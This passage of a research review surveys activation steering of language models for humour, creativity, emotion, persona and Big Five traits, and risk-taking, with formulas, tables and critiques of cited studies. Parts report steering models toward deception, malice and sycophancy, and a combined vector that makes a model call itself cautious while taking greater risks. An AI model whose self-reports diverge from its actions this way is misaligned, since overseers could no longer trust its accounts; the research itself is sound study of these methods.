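Their summary score counts only settings that leave the text usable. Let $t(c)$ be the highest humour score that any steering strength reaches with a coherence of at least $c$. The summary averages this over all levels of coherence from 80 up to $c_{\max}$, the highest level that every method in the comparison can reach:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{c_{\max} - 80}\int_{80}^{c_{\max}} t(c)\,dc$$

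Steering the residual stream at the end of the layer, the usual choice, scored 17.8. Steering the output of the whole attention layer scored 28.9, and steering the three heads scored 60.7. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering three heads also worked best for humour. Izawa and colleagues think that vectors extracted from the residual stream are noisier because it collects so much unrelated information, and that steering amplifies this noise.

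Removing humour was easier than adding it. When the system prompt asked for humour and the researchers subtracted the vector from the three heads, the suppression score was 100.0 in both models. Serious answers are closer to what these models normally write, and a model can leave out jokes without being able to write good ones.

The same three heads contributed most to all six traits in the study, including malice, enthusiasm and a chronic sense of failure, so they probably control tone in general. Izawa and colleagues call them "Style Modulation Heads". The study's definition of humour fits this interpretation, since it requires "playful, light-hearted, or witty language" but does not require that anyone find it funny.

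Humour appears harder to elicit from base models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B. They found that evil could be steered almost to its maximum after about 12 billion tokens of training, whereas humour "barely emerges by the end of pretraining", after roughly 6 trillion. They attribute this to humour's need for pragmatic competence, a grasp of what people intend and expect in a conversation.

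One early sample was playful in manner but far from a joke. The prompt began a sentence about Alex explaining how a refrigerator keeps things cold. The steered model continued with a woman who says there is ice in the freezer, smiles, and explains that it is called a freezer. The narrator "thought for sure it was a joke", and she replies that it isn't. The judge gave the sample 39.6 out of 100 for humour and 80.9 for coherence.

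The comparison between traits is somewhat biased against humour, however. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured steering strength as a fraction of the activation's average length, which makes strengths comparable. They used 0.3 for humour and 0.5 for each of the other traits, and steered humour at a different layer. They chose these values to keep the text coherent, so steering towards humour may have damaged the text at lower strengths. But part of humour's weaker effect could come from the weaker steering. They also cut off each answer after 64 tokens, or about 50 words, which leaves little room for a set-up and a punchline. Humour was easier to steer in a second model, Apertus-8B, even though that model was rarely humorous when prompted with a description of a witty character.

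### Human ratings of steered humour

Human tests of steered humour are scarce, and none of these studies reports how funny people found the steered answers. Izawa and colleagues found their model judge consistent with human evaluations, but the humour scores come from the judge. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings of steered answers from 190 people, but the ratings concern emotional tone.

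Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether people and a model judge agree about humour. They asked two people to compare pairs of answers, one scored below 20 for the trait by the judge and the other above 70, and recorded how often each person agreed with the judge's ranking.

| Trait | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 93% | 97% |
| Sycophancy | 90% | 93% |
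| Impoliteness | 93% | 97% |
| Humour | 87% | 86% |

Together, the two raters agreed with the judge on 86% of humour ratings and 94% of ratings for the other three traits. The gap is small and rests on only 122 humour ratings, but these pairs should have been easy, and agreement is probably lower for answers with middling scores. The test also doesn't show how often the raters agreed with each other, so the lower figure for humour could come from the judge scoring humour oddly or from the raters having different tastes.

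### Creativity in the 2024 comparison

Creativity was the hardest concept to steer in the 2024 study. On Llama-2-chat, the best setting varied the share of creative answers from 24% to 53%, half the range for humour. Mistral-instruct had a slightly wider range, 23% to 59%, but steering raised its perplexity more.

Many of the steered answers sound flamboyant. When asked what zodiac signs Tetris pieces would have, the steered Llama-2-chat praised the question and said the pieces had "a certain je ne sais quoi". With the vector subtracted, it replied that Tetris pieces are not people and have no zodiac signs. When a user's code didn't work, the model steered toward creativity blamed a glitch in the fabric of reality.

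These answers also resemble one another. Of the eight printed in the paper, five begin with "Ah", and three of those then mention an "age-old" question or debate, about beating Minecraft, showing love, and choosing between Linux and OpenBSD. Each opening might seem creative to a judge that sees one answer at a time, but probably not to someone who reads all eight.

The creativity judge was 81.8% accurate, less than the humour judge. The two judges also overlap, so some of the measured change in creativity may be a change in humour. The creativity judge's instructions explain "creative" as "funny, unexpected, inventive", and both judges were given the same model answer, a summary of *Treasure Island* that reads "Kermit and Tim Curry had a sword fight". A few labels are also debatable. An explanation of treasury management for ten-year-olds is labelled creative, but an internet-style story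 about a fan of romantic comedies, which the user wanted to end with an ironic twist, is not.

### A direction from creative writing

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity*, built a direction for creativity from instructions instead of rated answers. They took 500 story prompts from a creative writing dataset and had GPT-4o write an uncreative version of each. They then computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets, scaled it to length 1, and added it at layer 8 of Llama3-8B with a hand-picked strength of 3.

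They also used the direction $a$ to score text. For a story whose tokens have activations $h_1, \dots, h_T$, the score is roughly the average cosine similarity with the direction:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, a)$$

Stories from the creative prompts scored much higher than stories from the uncreative ones. When Llama3-8B rated the stories in words, it gave nearly all of them about 7 on a scale from 0 to 9, so its activations separated the two kinds of story better than its stated ratings did. Steered stories also scored high, but this is weaker evidence, because adding $a$ to an activation increases its cosine similarity with $a$ whether or not the story improves.

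A more independent test compared steered and unsteered stories written from the same uncreative prompts. Llama3-70B, a larger model, did about as well as a human annotator at picking the more creative story of each pair, with agreement above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the test used only one annotator and one steered model.

The vector may represent drama as much as creativity, because the contrasting prompts also differ in how eventful they are. One creative prompt asks for a news story about a space tanker that crashes and spills its cargo, while in the uncreative version the tanker delivers its cargo without incident. In another pair, a narrator who thinks he is dying becomes one who thinks he is tired. Dramatic events don't make a story creative, and a good writer could make an uneventful delivery interesting. Olson and colleagues warn that their notion of creativity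 is "heavily tied to creative writing and common subject matter therein".

Their samples support the warning. One prompt describes survivors of an apocalypse who follow the advice of a Magic Eight Ball, a fortune-telling toy, although nothing significant happens. Without steering, the output was a discussion of the premise and a question to the user about what it might mean. With steering, it was the start of a story in which a "grizzled survivor" asks the ball whether they will find salvation. In another test, the researchers steered four layers, one at a time, and asked for a boring story about an ordinary town. All four stories are set in a Midwestern town called Oakdale. The request for an ordinary town may explain some of the similarity, but the repeated name suggests limited creativity.

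### CreativityNeuro and three tests of divergent thinking

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) tested most thoroughly whether a creativity vector works beyond its own task. They compared activation steering with a method that edits the model's weights, using six Llama, Qwen and Phi models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, which psychologists treat as one part of creativity.

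The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program keeps the first seven valid words and looks up a vector $v_i$ for each in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. The score is 100 times the average distance between the words:

$$\text{DAT} = \frac{100}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\bigl(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\bigr)$$

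Three words with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would have an average distance of 0.8 and score 80. Schapiro and colleagues convert the models' scores into percentiles of a reference group of 9,297 people, whose average score was 78.3.

In the Alternative Uses Test, the model suggests unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, a paperclip or a fork. Human raters judge each use for originality, surprise and utility. In the Task Task, the model invents a challenge for a game show, and the raters judge its creativity and originality. A computer can score the word lists, but the other two tests need human raters.

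CreativityNeuro, the weight-editing method, starts from short creative and uncreative instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". For each weight $W_{ij}$, it multiplies the weight's size by the size of the inputs it receives, and adds this up over all tokens $t$ in the instructions:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{t} |W_{ij}|\,\|x_j^{(t)}\|$$

The method picks the weights with the highest scores on the creative instructions, leaves out those that also rank high on the uncreative ones, and multiplies the rest by $1 + \alpha$. It doesn't require generating or rating any answers.

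The activation vector needed more data, so Schapiro and colleagues had the models produce word lists, scored them, and subtracted the mean activation for the bottom quarter from the mean for the top quarter. They added the vector in the last 30% of the layers, which had worked best. On the word task, the steered models reached the 93.9th human percentile on average, compared with 94.1 for weight editing. The difference is negligible, and both figures are higher because the settings were chosen on the same task.

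They also tried building an activation vector from the creative and uncreative instructions alone, much as Olson and colleagues had done. This vector reached only 87.8, about the same as putting creative examples in the prompt (87.9). Activation steering therefore depended on the scored lists to succeed at this task.

For the other two tests, 720 people rated the answers, 30 for each combination of model, task and method. Each person rated five answers from the changed model and five from the original without knowing which was which. To correct for people who rate everything high or low, the researchers subtracted each person's average from their ratings and divided by that person's standard deviation. The table gives the average effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two models' average ratings in standard deviations. It also shows how repetitive the answers were.

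| Measure | Weight editing | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|
| Word task, human percentile | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| Alternative uses, originality | +0.36 | no reliable gain |
| Alternative uses, surprise | +0.43 | no reliable gain |
| Game show challenges, originality | +0.40 | no reliable gain |
| Game show challenges, creativity | +0.24 | no reliable gain |
| Word task, share of the ten most frequent words (originally 25.5%) | 15.3% | 18.9% |
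| Alternative uses, similarity of a model's answers | −2.4% | −6.6% |
| Game show challenges, similarity of a model's answers | −5.5% | −3.0% |

The gains from weight editing are moderate. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, an effect of 0.36 means that a random answer from the edited model is rated higher than a random answer from the original about 60% of the time. On the Alternative Uses Test, the gain in originality was statistically significant in four of the six models, and the gain in surprise was significant in five.

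Weight editing also made the suggested uses less practical. One top-rated answer was to hollow out a book and turn it into a giant marimba, which scored well for originality and surprise but below average for utility. Originality and utility were negatively correlated even in the original models' answers (−0.49). Analysed together, the three ratings improved by 15.2%, but the improvement was not statistically significant ($p = 0.18$). Weight editing may have mostly exchanged usefulness for novelty, and many definitions of creativity require both. Weight editing also lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test by 3.1 percentage points. When Schapiro and colleagues tried to spare the weights that matter for MMLU, accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points.

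On the two human-rated tests, activation steering made each model's answers less alike (last rows of the table), and on the Alternative Uses Test it did so more than weight editing. But people did not reliably find the individual answers more original. An unusual answer is not necessarily a good one, and someone who reads five answers will find it hard to notice variety across many.

Activation steering might still improve creativity on open-ended tasks. The vector came from lists of nouns, and Schapiro and colleagues chose its layers and strength for the same task, so it may represent little more than a preference for unrelated nouns. Weight editing started from broader instructions, so the comparison changes both the method and the source of the examples. A fairer test would be to build a vector from highly and poorly rated uses for a brick, then apply it while the model lists uses for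 a paperclip. Schapiro and colleagues also note that they tested only a standard form of steering, not methods that adapt the vector to the input.

### Why humour and creativity are difficult

Disagreement among raters is the explanation with the most direct evidence. People agreed with the judge less often about humour than about the other persona traits, and the 2024 judge matched the human labels less often for creativity than for any other concept it classified. But disagreement affects the measurement more than the steering. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels in each group is wrong at random, and let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the true average activations with and without the concept. The difference-in-means becomes

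$$v = \bigl[(1-e)\mu_+ + e\mu_-\bigr] - \bigl[(1-e)\mu_- + e\mu_+\bigr] = (1-2e)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

If 15% of the labels are wrong at random, the steering vector is 30% shorter but on average still points the same way, so a higher steering strength compensates. Systematic disagreement does more harm, because if some raters reward silliness and others dry wit, the vector will be a compromise between the two.

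The correction used for humour above changes the creativity range from 24% to 53% into about 9% to 55%. Creativity then moves by 46 percentage points and humour by 68, so a considerable gap remains. Disagreement also can't easily explain the CreativityNeuro results, because the same kind of raters, using the same scales, did notice the effect of weight editing.

Another possible explanation is that a good joke or idea depends on its context, which a constant vector can't adapt to. A pun that suits a casual greeting may be out of place in an answer about a medical problem, and a use for a brick is creative only in relation to bricks. Three findings support this indirectly. The direction for humour changes from one question to another, Olson and colleagues' direction is tied to story writing, and the vector from word lists didn't carry over to other tasks. The last two could also result from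 narrow examples, since a vector from more varied tasks might have worked more widely.

Finally, humour and creativity may be properties of a whole text rather than of single tokens. Winks and exclamation marks are easy to add because each takes only a few tokens and fits almost anywhere. A joke's set-up has to prepare for a punchline that comes much later, and adding the same vector at every token doesn't specify where either should go. This explanation fits the 2024 samples and the finding that activation steering worked on word lists but not on longer answers. However, that vector was also derived from word lists, so it may have worked on them because they were familiar rather than because they were short. Steering also made whole answers more varied, which shows that it can affect more than individual words. No experiment has yet separated the effects of length and familiarity, for instance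 by using one humour vector for both one-line replies and long stories and asking people to rate how funny the results are.

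## Emotional tone, personality traits and impersonation

Steering works for most emotions, even though readers disagree about how sad or angry a text sounds, much as they disagree about what is funny or original. This suggests that steering for humor and originality fails for some reason other than their subjectivity.

### Emotional tone

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, made steering vectors for six emotions, for positive and negative sentiment, and for Shakespearean English. For each style, they averaged the activations of example texts and subtracted the average for the other styles in the same dataset, so they didn't have to find an opposite for every emotion. They then added the vectors at layers 18 to 20 of Alpaca-7B while the model answered 99 prompts. About half asked for a fact, such as who painted the Mona Lisa,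 and the rest were subjective, such as a request to describe an artwork. Automatic classifiers detected a shift toward the intended tone in answers to the subjective prompts, but no notable change in the factual answers. At high strengths, some answers turned into nonsense.

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, the same group at the German Aerospace Center switched to an 8-billion-parameter variant of Llama 3 and asked people to rate the results. They steered all layers toward anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. The 19 prompts were mostly open-ended, such as a request for a letter to one's parents. For each prompt, ten people rated all 48 texts from 0 to 7 for each of the six emotions and for comprehensibility. The table shows the average rating of the target emotion at four of the strengths.

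| Target emotion | No steering | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |

Surprise was the exception, falling slightly from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at the highest strength.

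The researchers recommend a strength of about 0.15, because comprehensibility hardly changes up to that point. But the effect at that strength is a modest 0.7 to 1.3 points on the seven-point scale. For fear, a strength of 0.25 seems better. It raised the rating by 3.2 points and lowered comprehensibility only from 5.8 to 5.2. Steering toward disgust reduced comprehensibility more, to 4.7 at 0.25 and 2.8 at 0.35.

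Individual readers disagreed a great deal, even about the emotions that responded well to steering. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between texts rather than readers. For a single reader, it was 0.43 for disgust and 0.24 for sadness, so most of the variation came from the readers. Averaging the ratings of ten readers raised these figures to 0.87 and 0.71. Steering can therefore have a large effect on ratings averaged over enough readers, even when individuals judge the quality quite differently.

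For surprise, the single-reader figure was only 0.05. Low agreement may explain why steering failed, or the failure may equally explain the low agreement. The researchers calculated agreement across texts that differed only in steering strength, so if steering didn't change how surprised the texts sounded, readers had no differences to agree on. The dataset had 5,839 examples of surprise and only 814 of fear, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the failure. Perhaps surprise is more like a joke than a mood, because it depends on an event that breaks an expectation.

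Negative emotions also appeared together. Steering toward anger raised the anger rating by 2.2 points and the disgust rating by 2.0. This fits the usual definition of concept confusion, though angry texts written by people often sound disgusted too.

People and the automatic emotion classifier mostly agreed about the effect of steering strength. Across the eight strengths, the correlation between their average scores was at least 0.97 for disgust, fear and sadness, but it was 0.81 for joy, 0.76 for anger and 0.16 for surprise. Because these correlations compare averages, they don't show whether the classifier can replace a person on a single text. The classifier's score for anger never went much above 0.2 out of 1, while disgust passed 0.5, so researchers without human readers would probably have counted anger as a failure.

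Steering changed the content of the sample texts as well as their wording. Asked for a typical day in the life of a 1980s family, the unsteered model described bacon for breakfast, spaghetti for dinner and an evening of television. Steered toward anger, it wrote about children in hand-me-downs and a mother who washes clothes by hand because she can't afford a machine. A story leaves more room for such changes than a question like who painted the Mona Lisa, which fits the 2024 finding that steering hardly affected factual answers. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reports that, for open scenarios, emotional intensity as scored by GPT-4o rose with steering strength in three models.

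### Persona vectors

Researchers can find large collections of text labelled for emotion, but few for traits such as sycophancy or malice. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with the persona vectors introduced above, which they construct starting from a written description of the trait.

Given a description of evil as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people, a language model can write the contrasting instructions, the questions and a scoring rubric. Asked about a neighbour's lost wallet, for example, the model to be steered might advise keeping the cash under one instruction and returning everything under another. Before computing the vector, the researchers use a model judge to score all 200 replies, and discard those that are incoherent or didn't follow the instruction. According to Izawa and colleagues' description of the original procedure, Chen and colleagues chose the layer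 by trying every fourth one. The final test uses 20 questions that weren't used to make the vector.

This recipe works for any trait that someone can describe and the model can act out. Very early versions of OLMo-3-7B couldn't act out the trait when Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried them. The replies were incoherent or didn't show the trait, so there were no usable replies to average. The vector also represents the trait as the model performs it on request, which may be a caricature, and a judge with the same rubric may well give the exaggeration a high score.

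Once a model can express a trait, the vector for that trait can keep working through the rest of training. Vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted after 0.22% of pretraining still steered the finished assistant, even though they pointed in a fairly different direction from the vectors extracted at the end of pretraining (cosine similarity was only about 0.3). This suggests that assistant training doesn't create these traits.

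### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak (2025) made the broadest comparison using this method in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They made vectors for 50 behaviours and added them at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours included personality traits such as extraversion, misalignment behaviours such as deception, persona archetypes such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and formatting such as double spacing. GPT-4.1 scored the answers to 1,000 test prompts per behaviour. For comparison, they also gave the same model a one-line prompt telling it who to be.

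| Category | Steering | Prompting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

These mean trait scores don't measure answer quality. Across all behaviours, relevance to the question averaged 44.0 out of 100 with steering, compared with about 80 with prompting, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. The personality score of 90.8 is much less impressive if the steered model doesn't answer the question. The comparison also lacks an unsteered model, and because assistants are trained to be agreeable and conscientious, part of the 90.8 may not be due to steering.

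Bas and Novak also tried strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout, nearly to zero. Trait scores probably fell because incoherent text can't express a personality. Standard tests can miss this damage. In Izawa and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the MMLU exam changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths that ruined the model's ordinary writing. They also found that adding a trait damaged the text sooner and more sharply than removing one.

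Bas and Novak tested whether the separation between positive and negative examples predicts which behaviours respond to steering, and found no relationship with the mean trait score (r = −0.045). With 50 behaviours, the true correlation could still lie anywhere between about −0.32 and 0.24. They define separation both as a difference between the examples' activations and as a difference between their trait scores, so it isn't clear which of these failed to predict the score. If it was the difference in activations, the result is to be expected, because the distance between the two average activations is the length of the difference-in-means vector, and a longer vector has the same effect as a higher steering strength. How closely the activation differences of the example pairs align in direction is a more promising predictor.

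### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. A disposition such as neuroticism affects how the model says things, whereas speaking as Marie Curie requires facts about her life and work. The contrast is larger for single behaviours than in the averages. Steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, but 40 to 60 points lower on Marie Curie and on playing a doctor.

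Their data support only part of this. When they varied the steering strength, archetypes and format cues reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier. In the final comparison, personality and misalignment ranked above archetypes. Public figures ranked last in both analyses. The two analyses may have used different strengths or questions, but a ranking that depends on such choices is weak evidence about the concepts themselves.

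Steering scored about the same on misalignment behaviours (71.3) as on archetypes (67.1). The categories look so different because prompting scored 88.7 on archetypes but only 69.4 on misalignment, presumably because safety training makes the model less likely to follow a prompt that tells it to be manipulative. The gain on hallucination is also doubtful, because damaged text is full of false and unsupported statements, so a vector that merely breaks the model could score well. The need for biographical knowledge doesn't explain the format results. Writing in capital letters requires none, yet steering often did worse than prompting there, although it worked for double spacing.

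The failure on public figures is consistent enough to need an explanation, and the way these vectors are made suggests one. Suppose that when the model answers question $q$ as Marie Curie, its activation is

$$h_q + c + k_q$$

where $h_q$ is the activation for an ordinary answer, $c$ is whatever all her answers share, such as a formal first-person voice, and $k_q$ is the information that this particular question calls for. A question about her childhood needs Warsaw and a question about her work needs radium. The difference-in-means over $n$ questions is

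$$v = c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q} k_q$$

Averaging over 20 questions leaves the shared voice at full strength in the steering vector but reduces the information specific to each question to a twentieth of its original size. The vector also adds all 20 pieces of information to every answer, whether or not they are relevant. Restoring one piece to full strength would take a steering strength of 20, which would make the voice 20 times too strong. For questions outside the original 20, the vector adds no useful information. A prompt avoids this problem because the person's name stays in the text, and the model can use it to retrieve different facts for each question.

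On this account, the difficulty is that the right content changes with the question while the vector stays the same, rather than knowledge as such. Appropriateness had the same problem, and good jokes may too. By contrast, anger or extraversion can be expressed in much the same way in nearly any answer.

There is also evidence that steering can affect a model's identity when the details of that identity come from something else. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They subtracted the average role vector from each model's average activation in its normal assistant mode. The result, which they call the Assistant Axis, runs from the assistant at one end to characters such as bards and hermits at the other.

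To test the axis, researchers told the models to play one of 50 fairly assistant-like roles, such as a lawyer, and asked questions like "Who are you?" An unsteered model typically answered that it was a language model that could give legal advice. Steering it slightly away from the assistant end made it more likely to adopt the role fully, while stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical manner instead. Because the prompt named the role and the vector only weakened the model's usual identity, the experiment doesn't show that a vector alone can turn a model into a particular person. It does suggest that prompts and vectors work better together than alone on this kind of task.

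### The Big Five with a limit on damage

High personality scores don't always come at the price of damaged text. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered 14 models for the Big Five, the standard psychological model of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, they collected 500 first-person statements that express it, such as "I like to see the best in others", and 500 that express its opposite. They recorded the activations while the model stated them about itself, and used half the difference between the two averages:

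$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{2}$$

At strength 1, this vector moves an activation by half the distance between the averages of the two groups. Strength means the same thing at every layer, so Blas and colleagues could increase it in whole steps without guessing a suitable range. They stopped when the average fluency score fell below 95% of its unsteered level or when more than 5% of the answers became clearly less fluent.

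The models then wrote short answers to everyday situations, and GPT-5.1 rated each trait from 1 to 5. A method's effect is the average rating when it is used to raise a trait minus the average when it is used to lower it, so the largest possible effect is 4 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used, the effect was 3.1 points for steering and 2.7 for an established prompting method. Steering had a larger effect than prompting in 11 of the 14 models, and using both together had a larger effect than either alone in 13.

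However, fluent text can still be wrong or irrelevant. Blas and colleagues print an essay about *Finding Nemo* that Llama 3.1 8B wrote while they switched between vectors. In the passage steered toward sadism, Nemo's anxious father becomes a master of manipulation who "revels in the anguish of his son's psychological trauma". The passage is grammatical but of little use to anyone who wanted an essay about the film. A fluency limit removes gibberish but does little to improve relevance, which was the lower of the two quality scores in Bas and Novak's study.

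The traits didn't change independently either. The average absolute correlation between the steered trait and the other four was 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. The Big Five are correlated in people too, but the pattern matched the one psychologists expect in fewer than half of the cases. Steering one trait therefore also shifts others that wouldn't necessarily accompany it in a person.

Frising and Balcells (2025) had much less success in an earlier study, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then used linear regression to find directions that predict the scores. Steering along the extraversion direction changed which statements the model picked from a list, but had little visible effect on open-ended answers. When the prompt described an extroverted character, steering had no visible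 effect on the model's choices from the list either.

The two groups probably got different results because they steered differently. Frising and Balcells added their vector only at the last token of the prompt, while Blas and colleagues added theirs at every token of the answer and found that steering fewer tokens weakened the effect. Frising and Balcells also read the open-ended answers without scoring them, so they may have missed small changes. Their result with the character description is harder to dismiss. A trait vector that works with a neutral prompt may do nothing when the prompt already describes the model's character.

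### What a model says about itself and what it does

Big Five tests mostly measure how a model describes itself. Even when asked about an everyday situation like those Blas and colleagues used, the model gives an answer that begins "I would", which may not match what it does when it has to choose. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested self-report and behaviour separately in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*.

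Two gambling tasks from psychology measured behaviour. In one, the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how many times to pump up a balloon, with more to gain and more to lose each time. Two questionnaires collected self-reports, one on general personality and the other on willingness to take risks. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters took each test separately, so that answers on one couldn't influence another.

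Kocielnik and colleagues built vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups by the source of the examples. They measured a vector's effect by taking the difference between the results of adding it and subtracting it. They then divided that difference by the standard deviation of the differences for random vectors. Values below about 3.5 count as no effect. The table shows the median for each group.

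| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering vectors made from descriptions and personality profiles led the models to call themselves risk-takers but not to take more risks. In 40 combinations of method, model and task, none of these vectors clearly affected behaviour, and steering more strongly didn't change this. They included a persona vector made with Chen and colleagues' procedure.

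Vectors from the model's own choices did the opposite, though they may not represent a taste for risk either. Kocielnik and colleagues made them by comparing card games in which the model would turn over many cards with games in which it would turn over few. These games presumably differ in their odds, so the vectors could represent how good a bet looks. That would explain why they kept only 7% of their effect on the other task.

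Task instructions seemed to affect both, but mostly through their wording. One instruction told the model to "flip as many cards as possible", which is as much about large numbers as about risk. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for such cues, the vectors from the instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, too little to distinguish from the effect of random vectors. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of theirs.

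Since the two kinds of vector are almost at right angles, Kocielnik and colleagues could combine them at will. With $\hat B$ for a vector that changes behaviour, $\hat S$ for one that changes self-report, and a weight $\beta$ between 0.3 and 0.7, they used

$$v = (1-\beta)\,\hat B + s\,\beta\,\hat S, \qquad s = \pm 1$$

rescaled to a standard length. With $s = 1$, behaviour and self-report moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With $s = -1$, they moved in opposite directions in 77%, so that a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking greater risks. Ministral resisted this most, and even there it worked 69% of the time.

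These results cover one trait, small models and single decisions. For some traits, the distinction between self-description and action matters less. A model that flatters the user is sycophantic, regardless of its questionnaire answers. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector also changed what models did in *Among Us*, not only how they described themselves. But that vector came from situations in which the model had to be honest or deceive someone, not from a description of an honest person. The equivalent for an agent that handles money would be a vector made from cautious and reckless decisions, preferably in the same kind of task, and researchers would have to test it on further decisions rather than with a questionnaire.

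## Whether one direction works on every input

A vector that works on average can still be unreliable, because it may lower the score on some inputs, which are called anti-steerable. If steering raises the score by 2 on seven of ten inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other three, the average rises by 1.1. The average would be the same if steering raised all ten scores by 1.1. Until 2024, papers on steering mostly reported averages, so readers couldn't tell these two cases apart.

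### Effects on single inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how much the effect of steering varies from one input to the next. They used 40 datasets. Most came from a collection in which a language model wrote 1,000 test questions for each of many behaviours. Each question has two possible answers, labelled A and B or Yes and No. In the short-sightedness dataset, for example, the tested model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week.

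For each behaviour, Tan and colleagues made a difference-in-means vector from the activations at the answer label. They steered Llama-2-7b-chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14b-chat at layer 21. Their score uses logits, the numbers that a model computes for each token before it converts them into probabilities:

$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ is the other one. The odds of $y^+$ against $y^-$ are $e^m$, so raising $m$ by 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and lowering it by 1 cuts them to 37%. Tan and colleagues measured $m$ at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is their measure of steerability, and an input with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

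Every behaviour had inputs with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. For the behaviours that responded best, such as accepting a harmless change to the model's goals, most slopes clustered around a single value. For some others, including short-sightedness, the slopes formed two clusters.

When about half the inputs count as anti-steerable, the vector may have no systematic effect, since small random changes are negative about as often as positive. But in some datasets one of the two clusters lay below zero, so steering had a consistent effect in the wrong direction on a large group of inputs.

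### Answer position and other spurious cues

Part of the variation came from which label the desired answer had. Tan and colleagues shuffled the labels so that the desired answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No. Even so, the vector for accepting goal changes worked better when the desired answer was B, and one of the vectors for self-awareness worked better when it was A. Across datasets, steering tended to work better when the desired answer was Yes.

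This bias affects how much steering changes the answer, so correcting the model's initial preference for a letter doesn't remove it. It differs from language models' known tendency to favour certain answer positions, which affects the unsteered answer.

A vector's effect on the answer letter can split the inputs into two clusters. Suppose a vector changes the score for the behaviour by $g$ and also raises the logit of A relative to B by $k$. The slope is then $g + k$ on questions where A is the desired answer and $g - k$ where B is. With $g = 0.5$ and $k = 1.5$, the slopes are 2 and −1, so half of the inputs are anti-steerable even though the vector itself raises the score for the behaviour. Balanced examples make the letters cancel in the average activation, but they don't guarantee that the letters will have no effect in later layers.

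The A and B labels explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in many others, so other cues that nobody has identified probably matter too. Written answers have no such labels, but length, topic or a habitual opening phrase could affect steering in the same way.

### New prompts

In practice, people apply a steering vector to prompts other than those used to extract it. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to show more or less of the behaviour, either as the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompt mostly remained so. The rank correlation between steerability with the original prompts and with the changed ones was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average with the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen, and a few behaviours were much less steerable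 than the correlation would suggest.

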